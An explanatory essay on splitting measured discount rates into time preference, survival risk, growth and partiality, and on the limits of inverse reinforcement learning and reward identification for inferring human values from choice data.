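# Separating time preference from risk, growth and partiality in human choice data

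## The four things mixed together in a measured discount rate

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it is further in the future. Economists describe it with a discount rate, the percentage by which the weight falls for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in ten years counts for about three quarters as much as the same benefit today. Governments use discount rates to decide whether a flood barrier or a vaccine programme is worth its cost. Economists and psychologists estimate these rates from people's choices between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later.

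A measured discount rate is a single number, but people have several reasons for taking the earlier option. For this reason, *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of dozens of attempts to measure discount rates, distinguishes time discounting from time preference. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will arrive. Time preference means only wanting the same utility (the good an outcome does for someone) sooner rather than later. The economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 discounted-utility model, which became the standard one, combined every motive into one parameter, though Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the model requires.

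One experiment in the review suggests how much besides time preference a measured discount rate can include. In 1989, Uri Benzion and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had come to collect money they had earned, but the "financially solid" institute that owed it was temporarily short of funds. The respondents then named the later sum that would be as good as immediate payment. Their answers implied rates of 9% to 60% a year. But they had lived through three-digit inflation, they had some reason to doubt an institute that could not pay, and they may have expected to be richer later. Frederick and colleagues think that correcting for all this might leave no pure time preference. This is a conjecture, since they offer no corrected figure, but the answers don't rule it out.

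### The components and the composite weight

Four components matter most when the choice affects people in the distant future.

Pure time preference, with rate ρ, means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later, with everything else about it equal.

Existence uncertainty is doubt about whether the beneficiary or the benefit will still exist. The hazard rate h is the chance per year that it disappears, and S(t) is the chance that it lasts until year t.

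Expected growth, g, is the yearly rate at which the chooser expects future people to become better off. It lowers the weight on future money because an extra pound is worth less to richer people. Curvature, η, measures how fast that value falls as people get richer. Economists often assume that an extra pound is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c, so with η = 1 it is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows by a factor of exp(gt) over t years, the value of an extra pound is multiplied by exp(−ηgt).

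Partiality means giving more weight to people one has closer ties to. The weight on people living t years from now, relative to people today, is w(t), and it falls at a yearly rate θ.

Multiplying the four factors gives the composite weight on a benefit t years away:

D(t) = exp(−ρt) · S(t) · w(t) · exp(−ηgt)

If the hazard is constant, S(t) = exp(−ht). If ties weaken at a constant rate, w(t) = exp(−θt). The exponents then add up, so that D(t) = exp(−rt), with

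r = ρ + h + θ + ηg

The sum r is the composite discount rate, the one that fits the choices before anyone divides it.

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting a future outcome because it confers less utility from discounting future utility itself. Expected growth and doubt about survival are reasons for the first kind of discounting, because they affect how much good the outcome will do. Pure time preference and partiality lead to the second kind, because they concern how much the chooser cares about that good. Frederick also separates discounting one's own future utility from discounting other people's, which is where partiality comes in.

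Writers draw the line between partiality and pure time preference in different places. Moral philosophers largely agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that this agreement may come from neglecting agent-relative reasons, which a person has because of their own relation to those affected. His usage allows weakening ties to be a possible reason for pure time preference. If partiality instead has its own factor w(t), ρ covers only lateness, and the philosophers' agreement that ρ should be zero does not determine what θ should be.

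The product form assumes that the factors do not interact, but there is evidence that risk and delay do. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group of people 100 florins immediately or 110 florins in a month, and 82% took the immediate sum. They offered another group a 50% chance of each, and only 39% chose the immediate option. In the product form, a 50% chance multiplies both sides of the comparison by one half, so it cannot change which side is larger. Frederick and colleagues add that the smaller expected sums do not explain the shift, because people usually discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. Survival and growth may also interact. A catastrophe that killed many people would probably leave the survivors poorer, so g must stand for the growth expected if people survive.

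The product form doesn't by itself imply constant rates. They are a further assumption, which is doubtful for partiality. A woman may care much less about her great-grandchildren than about her children, yet hardly distinguish between strangers 300 and 330 years away. Mogensen discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that if fading ties justify discounting, the rate should decline with time.

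### One choice, four explanations

In the early 1990s, Cropper, Aydede and Portney gave more than 3,000 Americans hypothetical choices about pollution control (*Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, 1994). In one version, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one saving the 100 now and the other saving the 200 later. A follow-up question made the rejected programme more attractive.

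Someone who finds the two programmes equally good gives 200 later lives the same weight as 100 present ones, so D(25) = 1/2 and r = ln 2 / 25, about 2.8% a year. This person is patient by the survey's standards, since the median respondent wanted six lives in 25 years for each life today, or about 7% a year. Each row of the table attributes the whole 2.8% to one component and sets the other three to zero. The last column gives the respondents' reason that best matches the component, in their own words from the survey's Washington poll, and the share who gave it among those who chose the present programme every time.

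| Component | Values that fit | What the chooser thinks | Closest reason in Cropper and colleagues' poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | ρ = 2.8% | A life saved in 25 years counts half because it is later | One should live day by day (31.7%) |
| Existence uncertainty | S(25) = 1/2, h = 2.8% | There is a 50% chance that the later benefit fails | The future is uncertain (15.4%) |
| Partiality | w(25) = 1/2, θ = 2.8% | Strangers in the future get half the weight of people living now | The life I save may be my own, or my family is living now (6.5%) |
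| Growth expectations | ηg = 2.8% | Richer future people would rescue half of the 200 anyway | Technological progress will provide the means to save people later (31.3%) |

In the growth row, ηg stands for the rate at which expected progress makes the programme redundant. For example, a richer country may have found other ways to save 100 of the 200 lives, in which case the programme saves only the remaining 100. The formula for ηg came from money, and it needs this different reading for lives because a life is not worth less to the person living it when the country is richer.

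The stated reasons are decent evidence that all four ways of thinking occur in the population, but poor evidence of how much each contributes. They come only from people at one extreme, who gave a reason after choosing, and they match the four components only loosely. For example, a person who says one should live day by day may be impatient, or may just think the future unknowable. Cropper and colleagues also noticed that respondents who cited technology might not have been answering the intended question, which was about the value of lives and left cost aside. Those respondents had brought in a belief about the world that the survey never mentioned.

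Mixtures fit just as well as the pure cases. A chooser with ρ = 0.5%, h = 1%, θ = 0.3% and ηg = 1% is also indifferent between the two programmes. The combinations of non-negative rates that add up to 2.8% form a solid tetrahedron whose corners are the four rows of the table.

Even calculating the composite rate requires assuming that saving 200 people is twice as good as saving 100. In *Time Preference*, Cheung (2024) notes that a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may dislike waiting, or may simply get less out of a second apple. If the value of saving n lives rises as n^0.8, saving 200 is worth only about 1.74 times as much as saving 100, and the composite rate drops from 2.8% to 2.2%.

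The single rate also fits other delays poorly. In the same research, the median respondent wanted 2.3 lives in five years for each life today. Compounding that ratio over 25 years would give about 64 lives for one, but the median answer at 25 years was six. The five-year and 25-year medians come from different samples, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling.

### What the learning methods take in and give out

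In reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given a reward function, a numerical description of what is valuable in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of the situations people faced and what they did to infer a reward function that would explain their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the largest published application of IRL used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

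An IRL algorithm infers values from behaviour by inverting a behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a behavioural model as a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The rule includes discounting, so choosing a model usually fixes the form of discounting before any values are inferred.

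The most common behavioural model is the softmax rule, under which people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/σ)

Q(a) is the total value of option a, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. The sum runs over all available options, and σ sets the amount of noise. The person nearly always picks the best option when σ is close to zero and chooses almost at random when σ is very large. The log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their values, divided by σ.

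For the two programmes, the log-odds of choosing the present one are (100 − D(25)·Y)/σ, where each life saved today counts as one unit and the later programme saves Y lives. This is linear in Y. The intercept gives σ and the slope then gives D(25), so a survey that varies Y can recover both. With D(25) = 1/2, σ = 20 and Y = 160, the log-odds are 1 and about 73% of choices go to the present programme. All four rows of the table predict this share, and they agree at every other value of Y too, because only the product D(25) enters the rule. More answers would therefore give a more precise estimate of the product but would not help separate its factors.

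A reward model is simpler. It learns to score outputs or outcomes from pairs in which a person has marked the one they preferred. Training commonly uses the softmax rule with two options, so the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))). IRL represents delay separately through the discount factor γ, the weight on next year relative to this one, which is exp(−r), or about 0.973 for the person in the example. A reward model usually has no such parameter. "In 25 years" is part of the description of an outcome, so any discounting the raters did is included in the score.

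Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data would fix it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Rawat and Rust treat this as an inversion problem, asking whether only one combination of rewards, beliefs and discounting could have produced the observed behaviour. In the example, D(25) is identified, and so is r if the rates are constant. The four components are only partially identified, meaning that the data narrow them to a set, here the tetrahedron. This set is still informative, because no component can exceed 2.8% unless another is negative. Narrowing it further requires a different kind of data or a stronger assumption. This analysis assumes that the softmax rule is known. If we don't know how a person's values turn into choices, we can't separate their values from their errors using behaviour alone.

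### Why the division matters

Someone who only wants to predict choices needs only r. Its components matter to people who want to keep some and drop others, as public officials already do. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, builds its discount rate from separate terms. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, June 2026) gave these as 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for expected growth (with η = 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. Economists call a sum of this kind the Ramsey rule.

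Health had its own rate of 1.5%, on the argument that the growth term is irrelevant there. A benefit 25 years away counts for 42% of its face value at 3.5% and 69% at 1.5%. The policy centre CETEx recommended setting pure time preference to zero. With the other terms unchanged, the same benefit would then count for 48%.

Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate. They propose converting health benefits into money and then discounting them like everything else. They point out that if the money value of health rises by 2% a year, the result is materially the same as before. Growth is then counted in the size of the benefit instead of in the discount rate. An analyst who dropped the growth term from the rate and also let the benefit grow would correct for growth twice, which is an easy mistake to make without knowing what a given rate contains.

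Official discount rates don't fully separate these components either. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* explains that the 1% for catastrophic risk also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with incomes. Freeman and Groom warn against treating the Ramsey rule as an accounting identity. Still, officials chose and recorded each number separately, so they can remove any one of them.

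A record of human choices does not include such a list. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to act on the values people's choices reveal, but without their pure time preference, because the developer thinks a life in 25 years matters as much as a life today. The developer keeps the discount for doubt about survival, since there is no point in saving people who will not be there. If the person's discount was pure time preference, the correction raises D(25) from 1/2 to 1, and the later programme is preferred by 200 lives to 100. If the person thought the later benefit had a 50% chance of failing, there is nothing to correct and the two programmes remain equal. A developer who mistook that doubt for impatience would fund the later programme, expecting it to save 200 lives when the person expected 100.

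## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Before dividing a discount rate into components, an analyst has to decide whether the discounting reflects the person's values or a mistake. Someone who gives a life in 25 years half the weight of a life today may endorse that weighting, or they may be bad at picturing events 25 years away and later wish they had chosen differently. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the answer depends on the algorithm's behavioural model, so the analyst has to choose that model first, and no amount of choice data can determine it.

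### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this using a very general description of a person. It consists of a reward function R and a planner p, which covers everything between wanting and doing, including beliefs, forecasts, biases and slips. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy π, a full list of what the person does in every situation:

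p(R) = π

An algorithm observing the person must infer p and R from π alone, and any pair that produces π is compatible with the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the algorithm is given the whole policy. It can then predict every choice the person would make, so further observation would add nothing.

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The theorem also covers the reverse direction, that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function. An analyst who assumes the wrong planner may therefore still find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, with no sign of the mistake.

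Armstrong and Mindermann go on to build three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward, and they pair it with a reward of zero for everything.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its partner gives −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else. The two minus signs cancel.

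Consider again the choice between saving 100 people now and saving a larger number in 25 years. Suppose a respondent picks the present programme whenever the later one would save fewer than 200, and the later programme whenever it would save more. Every row of the table reproduces all these answers. The last column shows which programme is better under that row's reward function when the later one would save 160.

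| Planner | Reward | Better programme at 160 later lives |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A life now counts 1, a life in 25 years counts ½ | Present (100 against 80) |
| Short-sighted, halving anything 25 years away | Every life counts 1 | Later (160 against 100) |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Neither |
| Greedy | 1 for doing what the respondent does | Present, because the respondent picks it |
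| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing what the respondent does | Later, because the respondent rejects it |

The top two rows are the serious candidates. If the planner is accurate, discounting is one of the person's values, and an AI system that served this person would fund the present programme. If the planner is short-sighted and the reward is time-neutral, discounting is an error, and the system would overrule the person and save 160.

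The planner also contains beliefs, such as expected growth and doubt about survival, which are errors only if they are badly founded. Pure time preference and partiality are harder to place, because an analyst can treat either one as a value in the reward or as a bias in the planner.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference could separate values from errors. They measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

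A short instruction, applying the planner to the reward, recovers the policy from any compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few more instructions to write any of the three degenerate pairs, such as "always return π, and set the reward to zero". The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest compatible pair. The size of the constant depends on the programming language. The result covers only languages in which these few operations are short, because someone could design a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to a single character.

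Reversing the signs of a pair also adds almost no complexity. If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, so is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of its input before using it. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person who wants to save lives from a person who wants to lose them and consistently fails. It cannot separate the two serious readings of discounting either, because a program needs the factor exp(−0.028t) only once and is about equally long whether the factor is in the planner or in the reward.

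Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so favouring simpler pairs would lead to the wrong answer. A sensible account would have to state the size of every bias in every setting and settle what counts as irrational, which cultures and individuals disagree about. They call this claim about complexity a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the paper, because a complicated account can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if the behaviour really comes from complicated wants and biases. But the sign reversal and the tie over discounting don't depend on the conjecture.

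### How much an agent could lose

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result from that paper to an agent that cannot rule out any human reward function. Whatever this agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

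The proof compares a reward function with its negative. It starts with the reward function that has the largest gap between the best policy, which earns M, and the worst, which earns m. If the agent's policy earns G, it falls short of the best policy by M − G. Under the negated reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the agent's policy falls short of it by G − m. The two shortfalls add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more.

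In the survey, with 160 later lives and every life counting equally, the programmes differ by 60 lives. An agent that cannot tell whether the person wants more people saved or fewer can choose a programme by tossing a coin, and it will lose 30 lives on average whichever the person wants. No other plan guarantees a smaller average loss.

This worst case relies on a reward function that nobody takes seriously. Suppose the agent considers only the accurate planner and the short-sighted planner, and measures everything in lives saved today. Funding the present programme loses 60 if the person is short-sighted, and funding the later one loses 20 if the impatience is a value. An agent that funds the later programme with probability 3/4 has an expected loss of 15 in both cases. Ruling out absurd reward functions has halved the guaranteed loss without further data on the person's choices.

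### A patient person who looks impatient

Economists have worked out in detail how a short-sighted planner could arise. In Gabaix and Laibson (2022), *Myopia and Discounting*, people care about later utility exactly as much as present utility, but they have to estimate it, and their estimates get noisier with distance. A sensible forecaster pulls a noisy estimate towards the average for things of that kind. If that average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, people respond on average to only a fraction of the true value:

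D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

Here α is the noise variance added per year, divided by the variance of the true values. With α = 0.04, D(25) is 1/2. The survey respondent could therefore have no time preference.

Gabaix and Laibson list signs that would identify a patient person with poor foresight. Such people should discount less when they have more experience of the subject, more time to think, or training in imagining the future. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. Patient people with poor foresight should also have no wish to bind themselves in advance, because they don't expect to lose self-control. This sign is less useful, since people who have a self-control problem but don't foresee it won't want to bind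 themselves either.

All these signs are still behaviour, so Theorem 1 applies to them too. To interpret a fall in discounting as a corrected error, we must assume that thinking improves a person's forecasts without changing their values. That assumption is reasonable for ten extra minutes with a questionnaire, but much less safe for a month-long course on our duties to future generations, which might change what people care about.

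### Methods that add assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They concern what people want or what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot establish them. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

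Looking inside the decision process helps only if we make an assumption of this kind. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker, and she may want either to win the money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because they are good, she seems to want the money. If she infers from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and calls for that reason, she seems to want to flatter him. Both readings assume we know what the parts of her decision procedure stand for.

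Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specify a family of planners and jointly infer a person's utilities, beliefs, noise level, discount parameter k and planner type. Some types don't discount. The others give a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + kd). Of these, a naive type plans as if their later self will weigh things as they do now, while a sophisticated type correctly foresees giving in to whatever is close. The algorithm starts with uniform probabilities over a bounded range for each quantity and updates them on the person's actions.

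In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person takes a long detour that avoids the donut shop. The model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and can fit the café trip only as noise. When 50 people were shown the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of 7 points. This is weak support for the model's inference, because the margin includes an even split.

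The detour is useful evidence because it makes little sense for someone who simply likes donuts. A one-off choice between pollution programmes provides no similar evidence. Applying this method to time preference also raises a more basic problem. The model puts the weight 1/(1 + kd) in the planner and leaves the utilities undiscounted, so it treats all discounting as a distortion. It could never find that a person values earliness, because none of its hypotheses include that preference. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume a different planner, one that alternates between planning and acting. This lets them infer goals even from failed attempts, but the planner is still an assumption.

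### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner as well, using a neural network to model it. They simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned flawlessly, and others had biases such as hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon or overconfidence. Since the researchers knew the true rewards, they could score each method by the share of the available true reward that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

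They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the analyst knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. The average score was 89.5% with known rewards and about 86% with a planner that started out optimal and then adapted to the data. Training the same network to imitate softmax choosers gave 80%, and training it to imitate perfect choosers gave 67%.

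Fitting the planner and reward freely, without the optimal starting point, lowered the score to 2.6%. Yet the free fit predicted behaviour best. On new grids it predicted 72% of a flawless person's moves, against about 64% for the version with the optimal starting point. An analyst who compared the methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

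The network itself also lowered the score. When the people made no errors, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning biases. The loss was due to the limits of 2019 networks, and better ones may remove it, but the assumptions would still be needed.

Neither assumption transfers easily to the distant future. The method that assumes known rewards scored 98% to 99% on noisy hyperbolic discounters. But to use it on the pollution survey, an analyst would need related choices in which the true weight on later lives was already known, and that weight is what the analyst is trying to find. Assuming near-optimality favours reading impatience as a value. An accurate planner that counts later lives at one half already fits every answer, so a method that starts from an accurate planner would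 find nothing to correct.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that even with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, inferring what the person wants would remain an open problem. A perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces their mistakes, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to their values. To do better than the person, someone has to specify which parts of the behaviour to discard as errors, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that they are good enough for designing a city or setting policy. Decisions about lives 25 years away are closer to city design and policy.

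### People who are still learning

The methods described so far treat the planner as fixed, but people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees only the actions of someone still finding out what each option is worth. Suppose first that the learner's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can then work out which option is best, but not by how much. A learner who always takes the first option might find the others worthless or just as good.

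If the learner follows the softmax rule and their estimates converge on the true values, an observer who knows the amount of noise, σ, can recover the differences in value from the choice frequencies. For example, an option that the learner chooses twice as often as another is better by σ ln 2. The observer's average error shrinks as choices accumulate.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so they do not model discounting, but their results still matter for it. If experience reduces discounting, as Gabaix and Laibson predict, then pooling a person's early and late choices would count some early ignorance as impatience. The learners in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proofs see the reward after each action. But someone who funds a 25-year programme waits 25 years for the result, so there is little reason to expect their estimates to converge.

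### What to write down before fitting

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors. The theorem still allows them to be separated with an added assumption, and in the survey one is enough. The whole discount is a value if the planner is accurate, and an error if the reward is time-neutral and the person's beliefs are sound.

An assumption can also split the rate into values and error. Suppose that respondents first want 200 later lives in exchange for 100 present ones, but accept 150 after an extra half-hour to think. The composite rate falls from 2.8% to 1.6%. If thinking improves forecasts without changing values, at least 1.2 percentage points of the original rate were error.

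Support for such assumptions has to come from outside the choices. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and fully rational people. One option is to ask people what they regard as a mistake. In Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), *When Choices Are Mistakes*, participants said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then chose between lotteries. Those who broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider, and many revised their choice to fit the rule.

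The same design would work for time. A researcher could tell respondents that their answers give a life in 25 years half the weight of a life today, and ask whether they stand by that. Treating the revised answer as the person's value assumes that considered judgements should take priority over first ones. Many people would accept that assumption, but considered judgements also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

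A practitioner should therefore record the following before fitting anything:

- The choice rule, including the noise and the form of discounting. Even a known rule leaves some ambiguity about rewards.
- Whether each component counts as a value, a sound belief or an error. For example, a developer might treat pure time preference as an error and partiality as a value, and correct beliefs about survival only where there is better evidence.
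- The people and tasks that share one planner, and whether those people are still learning.
- The evidence that would change these classifications, such as a fall in discounting after more thought.

Rival classifications of which choices reflect values and which reflect errors fit the data equally well. If an analyst waits until after fitting to choose between them, they can pick whichever one gives the recommendation they prefer.

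Fitting at least one rival model also helps, because it shows where the advice changes. In the survey, the accurate-planner and short-sighted-planner models lead to different advice only when the later programme would save between 100 and 200 people. Both models lead to advice for the present programme below 100 and for the later one above 200, so a developer choosing between these two models needs to settle which is right only for programmes in between.

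## What sequences of choices leave open about rewards and discounting

Suppose an analyst knows that a person plans accurately and follows the softmax rule, and can observe the person's choices without limit. The choices still leave a great deal open about what the person values and how much they discount.

The pollution survey avoided part of this difficulty because it stated how many lives each programme would save and the analyst counted every life equally. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually works from a record of what people did, such as whether they insulated their house or retrained for a new job, so the algorithm has to infer both how good the results were for them and how heavily they discounted those results.

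### Any discount factor fits

Take a person who can invest this year at a cost c and collect a benefit B next year. If we measure rewards in units of the noise σ, the log-odds of investing are

−c + γB

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the person invests half the time. The log-odds are then zero, so γ = c/B. A person with γ = 0.9 behaves like this if the benefit is 1.11 times the cost, and a person with γ = 0.5 does so if the benefit is twice the cost. More observations would only confirm that the person invests half the time.

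Learning the benefit B from next year's choices doesn't help tell the two accounts apart. If B = 2, the cost is 1.8 with γ = 0.9 and 1 with γ = 0.5, and both accounts still fit.

The econometricians John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that this problem is general. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) restates the result as Theorem 1. For any discount factor the analyst picks, some reward function reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly. That function is unique if the analyst follows the usual convention of giving one option in every situation a reward of zero.

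The proof works backwards from the last period, where no future remains and the log-odds equal the differences in reward. One period earlier, the log-odds equal the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in expected future value. The analyst has already worked out the future value, so they discount it using the chosen γ, subtract the discounted difference, and call the remainder the difference in reward. They repeat this for each earlier period. The procedure works for any γ, because the reward is defined as whatever discounted future value does not explain.

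The theorem also covers people with a present-bias factor b, which further discounts everything that is not immediate. Any combination of b and γ fits their choices.

So an analyst cannot test a discount factor by checking how well the model fits. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, observe that researchers usually fix a plausible value such as 0.95. In the investment example, this makes the estimated benefit 1.05 times the cost. The model fits perfectly, but the estimate depends on a discount factor that the analyst supplied. To learn γ from the data, the analyst has to add something, such as an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some observed variable changes future prospects but not present reward.

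These results come from dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. They also apply to IRL, because *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard econometric model is the same as maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used form of IRL. The econometric version assumes that people always choose the best option, but have passing reasons for their choices that the analyst cannot see. The IRL version assumes that people get a small bonus for varying their behaviour. If the unseen reasons and the bonus have matching scales, both versions produce the same softmax probabilities and the same records of behaviour.

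Rawat and Rust give a reward function that always fits, log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. Its expected future value, including the softmax model's allowance for noise, is log Σ exp(log π(a)). The probabilities add up to one, so this equals log 1, or zero, in every situation. The discount factor γ therefore multiplies zero, so this reward function fits with every value of γ. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, except that this person does look ahead, but the future adds nothing to the value of any action.

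Even if we knew the discount factor γ, it could still combine time preference with other factors, such as the risk that the benefit will disappear. A γ of 0.9 may be a 0.95 chance that the benefit will still exist next year multiplied by a time-preference factor of 0.947. In yearly rates, that is a hazard of about 5.1% and pure time preference of about 5.4%. If the analyst models the disappearance of the benefit as an event in the person's environment, γ covers only the rest. Otherwise, the risk will affect the estimate of either γ or the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that when a model omits part of the person's situation, the learned reward can include the effects of their beliefs and constraints.

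### Potential shaping

Now suppose the analyst does know that γ is 0.9, and knows the person's beliefs too. This time the person invests only 29% of the time, so the log-odds are −0.9. At least two reward functions fit:

- With small stakes, investing costs 5.4 and pays 5, and −5.4 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.9.
- With large stakes, investing costs 18.9 and pays 20, and −18.9 + 0.9 × 20 = −0.9.

These rewards differ by what reinforcement learning researchers call potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as

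R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The potential Φ is a number assigned to each situation, and it is zero once the sequence ends. We get from small to large stakes by giving "having invested" a potential of −15 and every other situation a potential of zero. This lowers the reward for investing by 13.5 (0.9 × 15) and raises the reward for collecting by 15.

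The extra cost works like a deposit. The person pays it on entering a situation and gets it back on leaving, with just enough interest to make up for the wait. Over a whole sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the potentials cancel except that of the starting situation. The person can't choose where they start, so what remains is the same for every course of action, and their choices don't change.

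Kang also gives the converse. If the environment and discount factor are fixed, two reward functions over situations and actions produce the same softmax behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this from finite sets of situations and actions to continuous ones. The choices therefore leave one number undetermined for each situation. For example, a person with three options in each of ten situations has 30 rewards, but their choices reveal only 20 independent log-odds.

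Every reward that fits the person's behaviour recommends the same actions if the environment and discount factor stay the same, so someone advising the person under those conditions can use any of them. A developer who wants to remove the person's impatience needs to know which reward is correct. With γ = 1, investing is worth −0.4 under small stakes and +1.1 under large stakes, so the same record of behaviour supports opposite advice for a patient version of this person.

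Economists often fix the undetermined rewards by assuming that they know the reward of one option in each situation. Kang describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The assumption does not affect predicted choices at γ = 0.9, but it can change the advice at another γ. An analyst who sets the reward for collecting to zero for convenience will conclude that investing lowers the immediate reward by 0.9 and brings no later reward. Because of that assumed zero, the analyst would advise the patient version of the person never to invest.

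### When the environment changes

Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping can also predict different choices when the discount factor stays the same. Suppose one investment in ten now fails and pays nothing. The log-odds of investing fall to −1.35 under small stakes and −2.7 under large stakes, so the predicted share of investors is 21% or 6%. The predictions differ because the extra 13.5 was calculated when success was certain. The person still gives up the full 13.5 but receives the extra 15 only nine times in ten.

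An analyst could avoid this by making the reward depend on the actual outcome, so that the person pays the extra 13.5 only if the investment succeeds. Both rewards then predict 21% again. With such rewards, potential shaping leaves the best actions unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor.

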